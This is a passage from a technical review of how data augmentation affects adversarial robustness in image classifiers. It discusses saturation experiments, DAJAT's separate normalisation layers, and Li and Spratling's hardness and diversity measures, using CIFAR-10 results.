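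Adding the 12 operations to CutMix improved on CutMix alone by 0.59 points, but Rebuffi and colleagues reported no result for CutMix with all 15. The gain shows that tonal and geometric operations can improve on patching alone, but not that the three harmful ones had to be removed. The true gain may be smaller, because CutMix alone varied by 0.24 points between runs and the combination had 12 settings to choose from.

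A later experiment suggests that the number of operations may matter more than which ones are used. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) also restricted RandAugment to one operation at a time, using images that record many wavelengths of light. No single operation improved both clean and robust accuracy, but robustness rose steadily as the pool of operations became more varied.

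### Changing the pixel values of a whole dataset

Low-level statistics can have a very large effect on robustness when the test images change along with the training images. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) altered entire datasets while keeping the objects recognisable, then trained and tested networks on each altered version. Augmentation, by contrast, leaves the test images unchanged.

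For CIFAR-10, they used an operation they called saturation, which pushes each pixel value towards black or white. (It has nothing to do with vivid colours.) With x as the pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1 and p as the saturation level, the new value is

$$\hat{x}^{(p)} = \mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2} + \frac12$$

At p = 2, pixel values don't change. Raising p pushes them away from mid-grey, until every value is either 0 or 255 at p = ∞. Lowering p below 2 pulls them towards mid-grey. At p = 4, the orange pixel (200, 120, 46) becomes about (224, 97, 26), and the mid-grey values 127 and 128 end up 16 apart.

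Ding and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-4 on each version, once with standard training and once with adversarial training. They measured robust accuracy by attacking the saturated images with ten-step PGD at the usual budget of 8/255.

| Saturation level | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
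| 2 (original images) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| ∞ (only 0 and 255) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Saturation up to level 16 barely affected ordinary training but raised robust accuracy by 36 points. The attack had almost no effect on the fully saturated images.

MNIST's handwritten digits gave the same result in reverse. Most of their pixels are already black or white, and Ding and colleagues added grey by smoothing the edges. They replaced each pixel with the average of itself and its neighbours whenever that average was brighter. With a budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, robust accuracy fell from 95.1% on the original digits to 83.1% with the strongest smoothing, while clean accuracy after adversarial training fell only from 99.2% to 97.9%. Rounding every pixel to black or white raised robust accuracy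 to 98.1%.

PGD can overestimate robustness, so Ding and colleagues also used a training method that provides a provable upper limit on the percentage of test images the network would misclassify under any attack within the budget. The limit was 3.00% for the black-and-white digits and 37.70% for the original ones, so a weak attack can't explain the difference, at least on MNIST.

A simple example from the same paper shows how a change to the data can affect robustness without making the task any harder on clean images. Take random points with d values between 0 and 1, and label each point by whether its first value is above one half. An attacker who can change each value by ε can flip the label only of points close to the boundary, a share of 2ε. Now label the points by whether the average of all their values is above one half. The attacker can shift every value in the same direction, and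 the error rate of even a perfect classifier rises to at least

$$1-\frac{1}{4d\epsilon^2}$$

With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, the attacker succeeds on about 6% of points in the first version and more than 91% in the second. A one-to-one mapping turns one version into the other, so a classifier can label every clean point correctly in both.

Ding and colleagues tested two simple explanations for the effect in real images, and neither fully explained it. The first is that pixels at 0 or 255 can move in only one direction, which leaves the attacker less room. But letting the attack go beyond the valid range only lowered robust accuracy on the fully saturated images from 79.7% to 79.4%. The second is that saturation moves images of different classes further apart, which usually went with higher robustness. To test this, they rescaled the original and the black-and-white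 MNIST digits until their classes were only as far apart as those of a smoothed version. Robustness was still 94.6% for the original digits and 98.6% for the black-and-white ones, against 91.3% for the smoothed ones.

These results support Rebuffi and colleagues' view that low-level statistics matter for robustness, but they contradict the idea that a network needs fine gradations to become robust. Removing the gradations made robustness much easier to achieve, as long as they were removed from the test images too.

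That may help to explain why coarse posterising is harmful as an augmentation. At 2 bits, each value in a training image is one of only four, spaced 64 apart, so an attack that changes values by at most 8 can't make one look like another. A network can learn to resist the attack by in effect rounding each value to the nearest of the four. This defence doesn't work on ordinary test photographs, which contain all the values in between. But the same defence is possible at 3 bits, where posterising did very little harm, so it can be only part of the explanation.

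Invert allows an exact comparison between altering a dataset and augmenting it. If a network f is robust on ordinary photographs, a network that inverts its input and then applies f is just as robust on negatives, because inverting reverses the direction of a pixel change without altering its size. A dataset of negatives is therefore as hard to defend as the original. The loss of 5 to 7 points must come from training one network on negatives and testing it on ordinary photographs.

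## Colour changes trained through separate normalisation layers

If negatives do harm because one network has to learn two kinds of image at once, giving each kind a few parameters of its own might help. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) tried this in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*. They dispute Rebuffi and colleagues' rule that augmentations must preserve low-level features, and claim that changing colour and tone can improve robustness.

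Diverse Augmentation based Joint Adversarial Training (DAJAT) largely stops colour changes from lowering robust accuracy, but the improvement is much smaller than it appears from the headline results. Compared with a control that used only crops and flips, AutoAugment added about 0.6 percentage points of robust accuracy and 2.4 points of clean accuracy.

### Augmentation as a change of domain

Addepalli and colleagues treat the augmented training images as one domain (the source) and the test images as another (the target). They rely on a theorem that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues published in 2010 in *A theory of learning from different domains*:

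$$\epsilon_t(f) \le \epsilon_s(f) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal F\Delta\mathcal F}(s,t) + \lambda$$

Here f is the trained network, ε_s(f) is its error rate on augmented images and ε_t(f) is its error rate on test images. The set 𝓕 contains every network with the same architecture as f, whatever its weights.

The middle term is the shift between the two domains. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) explains that it depends on how often two networks in 𝓕 give different answers on each domain. The shift is the largest difference between these two disagreement rates across all pairs of networks in 𝓕.

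The last term, λ, is the joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single network in 𝓕 can reach. If λ is large, no network in 𝓕 does well on both domains, and *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) concludes that training on the source then can't produce a good classifier for the target.

The proof is short. Let f* be the network with the lowest total error.

- On a test image, f can be wrong only if f* is wrong or the two disagree. So ε_t(f) is at most ε_t(f*) plus their rate of disagreement on test images.
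- That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on augmented images by at most the shift.
- On an augmented image, the two can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_s(f) + ε_s(f*).

The bound is the sum of these terms. For example, if a network misclassifies 10% of augmented images, the shift is 5 points, and f* has error rates of 3% and 2%, the network misclassifies at most 20% of test images.

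Addepalli and colleagues derive three effects of augmentation from this. More varied images reduce overfitting, which lowers the error on new augmented images. Stronger changes widen the shift. A network with more capacity can fit both domains better, which lowers the joint error. Adversarial training already strains a network's capacity, so they expect small networks to benefit least from augmentation.

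They tested this by training networks on CIFAR-10 with either crops and flips or AutoAugment, then attacking both ordinary and AutoAugmented test images with GAMA, which gives results close to AutoAttack's.

| Network and training images | Clean accuracy, ordinary images | Robust accuracy, ordinary images | Robust accuracy, AutoAugmented images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, crops and flips | 82.41% | 50.00% | 37.07% |
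| ResNet-18, AutoAugment | 82.54% | 48.11% | 43.22% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, crops and flips | 86.71% | 55.58% | 40.83% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, AutoAugment | 86.80% | 53.99% | 48.98% |

AutoAugment lowered robust accuracy on ordinary images by 1.9 points for the small network and 1.6 for the large one. AutoAugmented images are also harder to classify under attack, even for networks trained on them.

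Li and Spratling found AutoAugment slightly helpful on a similar network, but their baseline overfitted badly. Addepalli and colleagues' baseline hardly overfitted, with a gap of about 0.1 points between its best and last epochs. AutoAugment therefore had almost no overfitting to reduce, and its drawbacks were easier to see.

The bound is too loose to explain these results by itself. The ResNet-18 trained with AutoAugment misclassified 56.8% of attacked AutoAugmented images but only 51.9% of attacked ordinary ones. The bound's first term alone is larger than the error it is supposed to limit, so the bound would hold whatever the shift was and doesn't explain a loss of 1.9 points.

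The theorem also compares two fixed sets of images, whereas an attacker generates new ones against each network. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* adds that estimating the shift is hard because it requires searching over all pairs of classifiers, and that the bound is practical only when each image has one definite label. The mixed labels of CutMix and MixUp don't meet this condition. The theory is more useful for identifying factors that matter than for predicting robust accuracy.

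### Whether attacks widen the shift

AutoAugment usually helps in ordinary training but fails in adversarial training. Addepalli and colleagues argue that this is because the shift between original and augmented images is wider when the images are attacked. A darkened photograph differs from the original in almost every pixel value, but a network can still extract similar features from both. An attack changes the pixels directly, so it may produce quite different perturbations for the two versions. In the researchers' plots, the perturbations for cropped and mirrored images looked like those for unaltered images, but the perturbations for AutoAugmented images did not.

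They also measured the shift with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard image network extracts from two sets of images. A lower distance means the sets are more alike.

| Augmentation compared with unaugmented images | FID, no attack | FID, both sets attacked | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 24.02 | 33.41 | 9.39 |
| AutoAugment | 37.62 | 43.75 | 6.13 |

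The attack widened the shift for AutoAugment, but it widened the shift for crops and flips more, so AutoAugment's disadvantage shrank from 13.6 to 10.3. These figures therefore don't explain why AutoAugment does worse relative to crops and flips in adversarial training than in ordinary training. FID may be the wrong measure, since its features come from a different network from the one under attack.

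Addepalli and colleagues call an augmentation simple if it preserves low-level features and complex if it doesn't. In the appendix, they also compare the two kinds by measuring the difference between the colour histograms of each augmented image and its original. The average difference was 134 for crops and flips, which are simple, and 289 for AutoAugment, which is complex.

They then matched every 8 × 8 patch of one image with the most similar patch of the other (or of its mirror image) and averaged the squared differences. The average was 43.7 for crops and flips and 51.4 for AutoAugment, with a standard deviation of about 24 across images. By these measures, AutoAugment changes the overall colours of an image far more than its local patterns. The AutoAugment averages include many mild cases, because the CIFAR-10 version leaves 22% of images unaltered.

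### How the method works

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep the responses inside the network on a common scale. Such a layer takes a response g and computes

$$\hat g = \gamma\,\frac{g-\mu}{\sigma} + b$$

In training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the responses in the current batch of images. At test time, the network uses running averages of these values from training. The network learns the scale γ and the shift b during training.

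Suppose one channel in the first layer has a mean response of 10 on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 4. Halving the brightness of the photographs halves both numbers, to 5 and 2. A response of 14 on a photograph becomes 7 on its dark copy, and each is one standard deviation above the mean for its kind of image. If the normalisation layer keeps separate statistics for the two kinds, it turns both responses into 1 (before applying γ and b). If it computes shared statistics from equal numbers of each, the mean is 7.5 and the standard deviation about 4, so the same two responses become 1.6 and −0.1. Later layers then receive different inputs for the same pattern.

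DAJAT has two complete sets of normalisation layers, one for simple and one for complex augmentations, and shares all other weights. The second set adds only about 0.05% to the number of parameters. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program makes one simple version of each photograph, with crops and flips, and usually two complex versions, with AutoAugment followed by crops and flips.
2. It attacks each version separately, with two steps.
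3. It computes the TRADES loss for each version, using the normalisation layers for that kind of augmentation.
4. It averages these losses and adds a penalty for differences between the predictions on the versions.
5. It temporarily moves the weights in a direction that raises the loss on the simple versions, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This technique, adversarial weight perturbation, favours weights that still work well after small changes.

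With T complex versions, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DAJAT}} = \frac{1}{T+1}\Big[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(x_{\mathrm{simple}}) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_{\mathrm{TR}}(x_{\mathrm{auto}(t)})\Big] + w\,\mathrm{JS}\big(f(x_{\mathrm{simple}}), f(x_{\mathrm{auto}(1)}),\dots,f(x_{\mathrm{auto}(T)})\big)$$

L_TR is the TRADES loss, JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the weight w was usually between 1 and 3. The JS term compares predictions on the unattacked versions, whereas Tack and colleagues' consistency loss compares predictions on attacked copies. With two complex versions, the JS term raised clean accuracy from 85.07% to 85.99%, but robust accuracy only from 51.53% to 51.71%.

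Two-step attacks save computation, but they risk the sudden loss of robustness that can occur in fast adversarial training. The program therefore raises the perturbation budget gradually from 0 to 8/255 during training. On a Wide ResNet-34-10, a fixed budget gave a final robust accuracy of 31.01% without weight averaging, while the rising budget gave 56.98%.

At test time, the network uses only the normalisation layers for simple augmentations, because ordinary test photographs resemble cropped and mirrored ones most.

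### The cost of sharing the normalisation layers

Addepalli and colleagues removed the separate normalisation layers to measure their effect. In this test, they trained a ResNet-18 with three AutoAugment versions of each photograph and a Wide ResNet-34-10 with two.

| Network and normalisation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, separate layers | 86.67% | 51.81% |
| ResNet-18, shared layers | 86.68% | 43.57% |
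| ResNet-18, shared layers, no JS term | 75.64% | 4.20% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, separate layers | 88.90% | 57.22% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, separate μ and σ only | 88.61% | 56.91% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, separate γ and b only | 88.86% | 57.01% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, shared layers | 89.08% | 53.86% |

Sharing the layers lowered the ResNet-18's robust accuracy by 8.2 points and left its clean accuracy unchanged. The larger network lost 3.4 points. Separating either pair of values avoided nearly all of this loss.

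The learned values of γ and b differed most between the two sets in the early layers and grew more alike in the deeper ones. This makes sense if the separate layers correct for differences in colour and tone, which affect the early layers most directly. Switching to the normalisation layers for AutoAugment at test time lowered the same Wide ResNet's robust accuracy on ordinary photographs from 57.22% to 44.45%.

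A network with shared normalisation layers does not always lose eight points when it trains on both kinds of image. Addepalli and colleagues also trained their baseline, which has only one set of these layers, on batches that were half simple and half AutoAugmented. The ResNet-18 reached 50.01%, the same as with crops and flips alone. Even the ResNet-18 trained only on AutoAugmented images reached 48.11%. Something else about the shared version of DAJAT must have lowered its score to 43.57%.

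One possible cause is a mismatch in normalisation between training and testing. If the program sends each version of the images through the network as a separate batch, a shared layer uses the statistics of one version at a time in training, but a blend of both at test time. A mixed batch avoids this because its statistics are already blended in training. Separate values of γ and b might compensate for the mismatch, although the paper doesn't test this. The result of 4.20% without the JS term looks more like a failed training run than a normal effect of sharing.

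### AutoAugment's share of the gain

The headline comparison sets DAJAT against TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation and weight averaging, both trained for 200 epochs. Under AutoAttack, DAJAT raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.45% to 52.50% for the ResNet-18 and from 56.17% to 57.81% for the Wide ResNet-34-10. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 1.7 and 3.2 points. Clean accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 6 to 8 on CIFAR-100. (The 3.2-point gain is a little flattering, because the baseline had scored 0.9 points higher after only 110 epochs.)

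Larger networks gained more, as the theory predicts. After 110 epochs on CIFAR-100, the gain in robust accuracy was 1.7 points for the Wide ResNet-34-10 and 2.7 points for the Wide ResNet-34-20, which has at least twice as many weights.

DAJAT may have gained some of its clean accuracy by losing robustness to stronger attacks. When Addepalli and colleagues doubled the maximum perturbation to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, DAJAT scored lower than its baseline, with 16.33% compared with 19.23% for the ResNet-18 and 19.73% compared with 23.27% for the Wide ResNet-34-10.

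These comparisons also change several things at once, because DAJAT trains on more versions of each photograph, adds the JS term and uses a different attack schedule. A better control keeps the method the same but makes every version with only crops and flips. The table gives this comparison for the ResNet-18 under GAMA, after 110 epochs.

| Versions added to the first simple one | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
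|---|---|---|
| None | 82.41% | 50.00% |
| One simple | 83.69% | 51.30% |
| One AutoAugment | 84.94% | 51.23% |
| Two simple | 83.62% | 51.09% |
| Two AutoAugment | 85.99% | 51.71% |

With two added versions, AutoAugment gave 0.62 points more robust accuracy and 2.37 points more clean accuracy than crops and flips. The total gain in robust accuracy was 1.71 points, of which 1.09 came without colour changes. With one added version, AutoAugment gave no more robust accuracy than crops and flips, but 1.25 points more clean accuracy.

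The 0.62-point difference is probably larger than the variation between training runs. Three runs of DAJAT without weight averaging had a standard deviation of 0.07 points. The choice of test images adds about half a point of uncertainty to each score, but less to the difference between the scores. The gain in clean accuracy is much clearer.

### Two scores for the same control

The paper also gives a very different result for a network with two simple versions. This network had 83.93% clean accuracy and 49.88% robust accuracy, compared with 83.69% and 51.30% in the table above. Both results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under GAMA.

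Whether one AutoAugment version helps depends on the control. In the series with the lower control score, one simple and one AutoAugment version reached 51.27% robust accuracy, 1.39 points more than two simple versions, while two AutoAugment versions reached 49.71%. Addepalli and colleagues conclude from this series that combining simple and complex augmentations works better than using two of the same kind. The advantage disappears when the comparison uses the other control, which scored 51.30%.

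The difference of 1.42 points is about 20 times the standard deviation between runs, so chance can't plausibly explain it. The JS term probably doesn't explain it either, because Addepalli and colleagues cite the 49.88% network as evidence that the term helps, and they say they left it out of the other series only for CutMix and MixUp.

The 49.88% network may have used shared normalisation layers and the 51.30% network separate ones, since there is no obvious reason for a second set when both versions of a photograph come from the same augmentation. That would mean the second set improves robustness even without any difference in augmentation, which the domain theory doesn't predict.

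The training settings may also have differed in other ways. Results for the combination of one simple and one AutoAugment version also differ between the two series, mainly in clean accuracy (85.60% and 84.94%). Neither the paper nor its earlier workshop version, which contains the same two control scores, explains the difference. The training code is public, so someone could settle the question by training two simple versions with shared layers and then with separate ones.

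Until then, the control at 51.30% is safer for judging augmentations, because its series was meant to vary only the augmentation. The series with the lower score also has no control with three simple versions, so it can't be used to measure what two AutoAugment versions add.

### The operations inside AutoAugment

Addepalli and colleagues then tested parts of AutoAugment on the ResNet-18. They first used each part in place of the usual augmentation, and then within DAJAT, with one simple and one complex version of each photograph.

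| Augmentation | Robust, used directly | Robust, within DAJAT | Clean, used directly | Clean, within DAJAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour balance | 49.87% | 51.48% | 82.31% | 84.39% |
| AutoAugment without shear, rotation and translation | 48.80% | 51.40% | 83.70% | 84.94% |
| AutoAugment | 48.11% | 51.23% | 82.54% | 84.94% |
| Brightness | 46.42% | 50.94% | 82.11% | 84.56% |
| Contrast | 46.54% | 50.77% | 82.45% | 84.21% |
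| Sharpness | 49.85% | 50.54% | 81.78% | 84.30% |

When AutoAugment replaced the usual augmentation, removing shear, rotation and translation raised robust accuracy by 0.69 points and clean accuracy by 1.16. Within DAJAT, removing them raised robust accuracy by only 0.17 points. The researchers removed all three together, so the results don't show which one lowered accuracy.

AutoAugment worked better without geometric operations, even though they disturb local detail much less than most tonal operations do. This result fits poorly with the rule about low-level features.

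Colour balance gave the highest robust accuracy within DAJAT. When it was used directly, robust accuracy was only 0.13 points below the 50.00% for crops and flips, and with sharpness it was 0.15 points below. Colour balance and sharpness both change low-level features, so under a strict version of the rule they should have caused a clearer loss.

Brightness and contrast fit the rule better. When Addepalli and colleagues used them directly, each lowered robust accuracy by about 3.5 points. Rebuffi and colleagues had found both slightly better than their median operation. The two studies may have applied them at different strengths, but Addepalli and colleagues don't state theirs.

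Within DAJAT, brightness and contrast scored 50.94% and 50.77%, more than four points better than when used directly and slightly above the basic method's 50.00%. Addepalli and colleagues therefore conclude that there is no need to select augmentations carefully. However, the control with two simple versions scored 51.30%. Colour balance beat it by 0.18 points, while brightness fell short by 0.36, contrast by 0.53 and sharpness by 0.76. DAJAT removed most of the harm from brightness and contrast, but for robust accuracy they were still no better than another crop and flip. All four operations raised clean accuracy, by 0.5 to 0.9 points.

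Separate normalisation layers could explain why brightness and contrast recovered so strongly, since both mainly rescale pixel values and a normalisation layer can undo much of that. But adding a simple version also raised CutMix by 9.3 points, to 50.90%, and MixUp by 5.1 points, to 50.18%. Much of the improvement may therefore come just from including simple images.

Addepalli and colleagues also didn't separately test invert, posterise or solarise, the operations that did most harm in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiment, although AutoAugment's pool includes all three. Addepalli and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether a second set of normalisation layers would make inverted images harmless.

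### Colour changes compared with Cutout and CutMix

DAJAT worked about equally well with augmentations that preserve most low-level features and with ones that don't. The table shows results for the ResNet-18 trained with one simple and two complex versions of each photograph. The CutMix result comes from a variant of the network that uses the Swish activation function.

| Augmentation for the complex versions | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
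|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 85.99% | 51.71% |
| Colour jitter | 84.85% | 51.62% |
| Cutout | 85.11% | 51.60% |
| CutMix, with Swish | 85.49% | 51.58% |
| RandAugment | 85.47% | 51.33% |
| Crops and flips | 83.62% | 51.09% |
| AugMix | 85.18% | 50.51% |
| MixUp | 84.24% | 50.01% |

Cutout and colour jitter differ by 0.02 points in robust accuracy, even though Cutout changes only the pixels inside its patch and colour jitter changes nearly every pixel. AutoAugment is ahead of Cutout by only 0.11 points in robust accuracy and 0.88 in clean accuracy. Whether the added images preserve low-level features therefore seems to matter little for robustness, provided the network also trains on simple ones and has separate normalisation layers.

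Normalisation also helps explain why CutMix alone did so badly in Addepalli and colleagues' first attempts. They repeated the test using Rade's reimplementation of DeepMind's training procedure, training a PreAct ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, and CutMix alone reached 49.18% robust accuracy. Rade's code uses the Swish activation function and exempts the normalisation layers from weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero. When they replaced Swish with the more common ReLU, robust accuracy fell to 46.60%. When they kept Swish but applied weight decay to the normalisation layers, it fell to 36.36%.

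## How hard and how varied an augmentation should be

Cutout and colour jitter have both helped robust networks in some experiments, although cutout leaves most pixels unchanged and colour jitter alters nearly all of them. Li and Spratling proposed that hardness and diversity explain which augmentations help. Hardness is how much an augmentation lowers the robust accuracy of a network trained without it. Diversity is how many different versions of an image the augmentation can produce. They concluded that an augmentation for adversarial training should be as diverse as possible but only moderately hard, and that the right hardness depends on the network's capacity.

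Their results are good evidence that an augmentation's strength has to suit the network. The evidence that diversity helps is weaker, because most of it consists of PGD scores from one small network at the end of training.

The ideas of hardness and variety both came from ordinary training. *Affinity and Diversity* (2020) compared many augmentations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by how close they kept images to the original data and how hard the augmented images were to learn. Neither measure predicted accuracy well by itself, and the best augmentations balanced the two. *AugMax* (2021) blended random augmentations in the proportions that most increased the network's loss.

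Li and Spratling wrote that *AugMax* and *Affinity and Diversity* both recommend making augmentation as hard and as diverse as possible, but that in adversarial training too much hardness does damage. *AugMax* does recommend this, but *Affinity and Diversity* recommends staying close to the original data, which is nearly the opposite of hardness. Ordinary and adversarial training may therefore differ less on this point than Li and Spratling suggested.

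### Measuring hardness

Li and Spratling defined hardness as a ratio of two robust accuracies:

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\mathrm{Rob}(M, D)}{\mathrm{Rob}(M, D')}$$

An augmentation's hardness is a network's robust accuracy on the ordinary test set divided by its robust accuracy on the same test set after augmentation. The network has had adversarial training without augmentation, and robust accuracy is measured under 50-step PGD. One such network scored 46.93% on ordinary test images, so an augmentation that lowers this to 30% has a hardness of 46.93 / 30 = 1.56. Rotating the images by 15 degrees has about this effect, and so does a horizontal shear with a slope of 0.4.

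They used the ratio to put 12 operations on a common scale with seven levels. Across these levels, M's robust accuracy falls from 45% to 15% in steps of 5 percentage points. The table shows the settings for some of the operations at three levels.

| Operation | Level 1 (hardness 1.04) | Level 4 (hardness 1.56) | Level 7 (hardness 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 3 degrees | 15 degrees | 31 degrees |
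| Horizontal shear, slope | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Horizontal shift | 1 pixel | 6 pixels | 11 pixels |
| Contrast, factor | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Brightness, factor | 0.92 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Solarise, threshold | 253 | 210 | 172 |
| Cutout, width of square | 3 pixels | 11 pixels | 18 pixels |

The other five were vertical shear, vertical shift, colour, sharpness and a new kind of crop called Cropshift. Colour and sharpness have settings for only the first three levels, probably because even making images nearly grey or fully blurred doesn't lower M's robust accuracy to 30%. Posterise and invert, which did the most harm in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiment, were not among the 12.

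Li and Spratling then trained a separate Wide ResNet-34-1 on CIFAR-10 for each operation at each level. They applied the operation to half of the images, chosen at random. To keep diversity low, they chose the position of Cutout's square at random once before training and used it throughout. The results are averages over five runs.

### Three phases of rising hardness

Harder augmentation consistently reduced robust overfitting, but its effect on accuracy went through roughly three phases.

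In the first phase, clean and robust accuracy rise together because the network has spare capacity for more complex data. Only some operations showed this phase, such as Cropshift at levels 1 and 2. In the second phase, robust accuracy continues to rise while clean accuracy falls. The network can no longer fit the altered images well, but the reduction in overfitting still helps robust accuracy more than the poorer fit hurts it. In the third phase, the network fits the images so poorly that both accuracies fall, even though the gap between the best and end checkpoints keeps shrinking.

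For the third phase, the paper refers to its tests of whole recipes, which ranged from crops and flips, through Cutout, to AutoAugment and TrivialAugment. TrivialAugment applies one random operation at a random strength to each image. Li and Spratling's main benchmark gives scores for the same recipes on the same narrow network, at the end of training and under AutoAttack.

| Recipe, from easiest to hardest | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
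|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 78.96% | 43.84% |
| With Cutout, 8 pixels | 78.41% | 44.43% |
| With AutoAugment and Cutout | 74.93% | 43.28% |
| With TrivialAugment and Cutout | 73.37% | 41.92% |

TrivialAugment was clearly worse than Cutout, with robust accuracy 2.5 points lower and clean accuracy 5.0 points lower. Cutout's 0.59-point gain over crops and flips could be noise, because the baseline's standard deviation between runs was 0.55 points.

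These recipes become more diverse as well as harder. Li and Spratling argued that diversity can't explain the fall, since it helped in their other experiments. But AutoAugment and TrivialAugment also include operations such as posterise and solarise, so Rebuffi and colleagues' rule about low-level features also predicts the fall. The recipes' results on larger networks are a better test of the two explanations.

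Hardness doesn't reliably rank single operations either. The stronger shear in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiment had a slope of 0.15, which is between levels 1 and 2 on Li and Spratling's scale. Their darkest brightness setting, a factor of 0.55, is slightly beyond level 7. Yet brightness scored 0.59 points above the median operation at that strength, while horizontal shear scored 0.68 below it. Both differences could be noise, and Rebuffi and colleagues used a far wider network, but their results don't suggest that the brightness setting was much too hard.

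### Where the measure fails

Colour and translation did not follow the pattern. At level 3, colour and both directions of translation suddenly stopped helping, and the networks overfitted as much as those trained without augmentation. Translation helped at other levels, but increasing the shift had no consistent effect.

Li and Spratling suspected that the colour augmentation reduced diversity. At level 3, the colour factor is 0.1, which turns every photograph almost grey. Gowal and colleagues got a small gain from greyscale, but they converted only 20% of the images.

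They explained the translation results by the layout of CIFAR-10 photographs. The object is usually in the centre, so a shift mostly removes background and adds a black strip at one edge. The strip is new to the network, but widening it adds little further complexity. This explanation seems to conflict with the calibration, in which a horizontal shift of 11 pixels reduced M's robust accuracy from 46.93% to 15%. Shifted images are evidently very hard for a network that has never seen any, but they may be quite easy to learn.

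Li and Spratling acknowledged this defect in their measure. It records how poorly an existing network handles augmented images, whereas robust overfitting depends on how difficult those images are to fit during training. The two usually go together, but an operation that makes the same large change every time can produce images that an existing network handles poorly but that are easy to learn during training.

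Whether an operation preserves or changes low-level features does not explain which operations were exceptions. Translation was an exception even though it preserves almost all local detail, and solarising was not, although it creates false edges.

### Diversity of type, place and strength

Li and Spratling varied diversity in three ways while trying to hold hardness constant, again on the Wide ResNet-34-1.

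One experiment varied the type of operation by drawing M operations from a pool of ten, all at about the same hardness. During training, the program applied one of the M operations to each image it altered. As M rose from 0 to 10, overfitting shrank, and both clean and robust accuracy were higher at the end of training. The trend was stronger at hardness level 3 than at levels 1 and 2.

Part of that trend may come from hardness or from which operations were in the pool, rather than from diversity. Going from no operations to one makes the augmentation harder as well as more diverse. The level 3 pool included colour and the two translations, which gave no benefit by themselves at that level. A set of up to three operations could consist entirely of these, but a larger set always included others.

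The second experiment varied where the augmentation was applied. A 4-pixel square fits into a 32-pixel image in 841 positions, while a rotation of fixed strength has only two versions, clockwise and anticlockwise. Li and Spratling compared Cutout with a variant that always removes the same square, and compared Cropshift with a similarly fixed variant. Random placement greatly reduced overfitting and raised both accuracies at nearly every level of hardness. This is the clearest of the three results, although the fixed variant is an extreme case, because a network can learn to rely on the rest of the image when the same square is always removed.

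In one comparison, augmentation strength was either fixed at level 4 or drawn at random from levels 3 to 5, 2 to 6 or 1 to 7, which widened the spread but kept the average at level 4. Widening the spread clearly raised robust accuracy for only three of the ten operations (rotation and the fixed-place variants of Cutout and Cropshift), but it raised clean accuracy for nearly all ten.

All three experiments measured robust accuracy with 50-step PGD at the last epoch. Measuring at the last epoch exaggerates the benefit of anything that slows overfitting. PGD may also be unreliable for testing varied augmentation. Li and Spratling switched to AutoAttack for their tests of whole recipes because PGD had overestimated the robustness of models trained with AutoAugment, and a random mix of ten colour and shape operations resembles AutoAugment. Repeating the type experiment with AutoAttack at both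 checkpoints would show how much of the benefit is real.

### Tests of variety by other researchers

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that augmentation helps because it adds variety. The experiments used a version of CIFAR-10 in which a few classes have most of the images. All seven augmentations tested, including MixUp, Cutout and RandAugment, raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD above that of the baseline's best checkpoint.

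Yue and colleagues then restricted RandAugment to one operation at a time. Only contrast improved robust accuracy, while solarise, AutoContrast and equalise clearly lowered it. They attributed this to the limited variety that one operation can produce, and tested the idea further with pools of randomly chosen operations. In a similar experiment, *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* found that only rotation improved robustness by itself, and only slightly.

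Another reason for the poor results is that both experiments applied the single operation to every training image. Equalise has no random strength, so a network trained only on equalised photographs sees one fixed version of each and is then tested on ordinary photographs. A larger pool reduces this mismatch as well as adding variety, because some of its operations produce images closer to ordinary ones. Yue and colleagues' full pool even included an operation that changes nothing. Li and Spratling largely avoided the mismatch by leaving half of the images unaltered.

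Results for equalise also conflict between studies. Yue and colleagues found it among the worst single operations, but Rebuffi and colleagues found it slightly better than the median at both strengths. Rebuffi and colleagues probably left some images unaltered, which could explain the difference.

### Cropshift

Li and Spratling designed Cropshift to replace pad-and-crop with a more varied operation whose hardness is easier to control. Its strength N is the total number of rows and columns it removes. For each image, the program:

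1. divides N at random between rows and columns;
2. cuts a window of the remaining size from a random position in the image;
3. pastes the window at a random position on a black 32 × 32 canvas.

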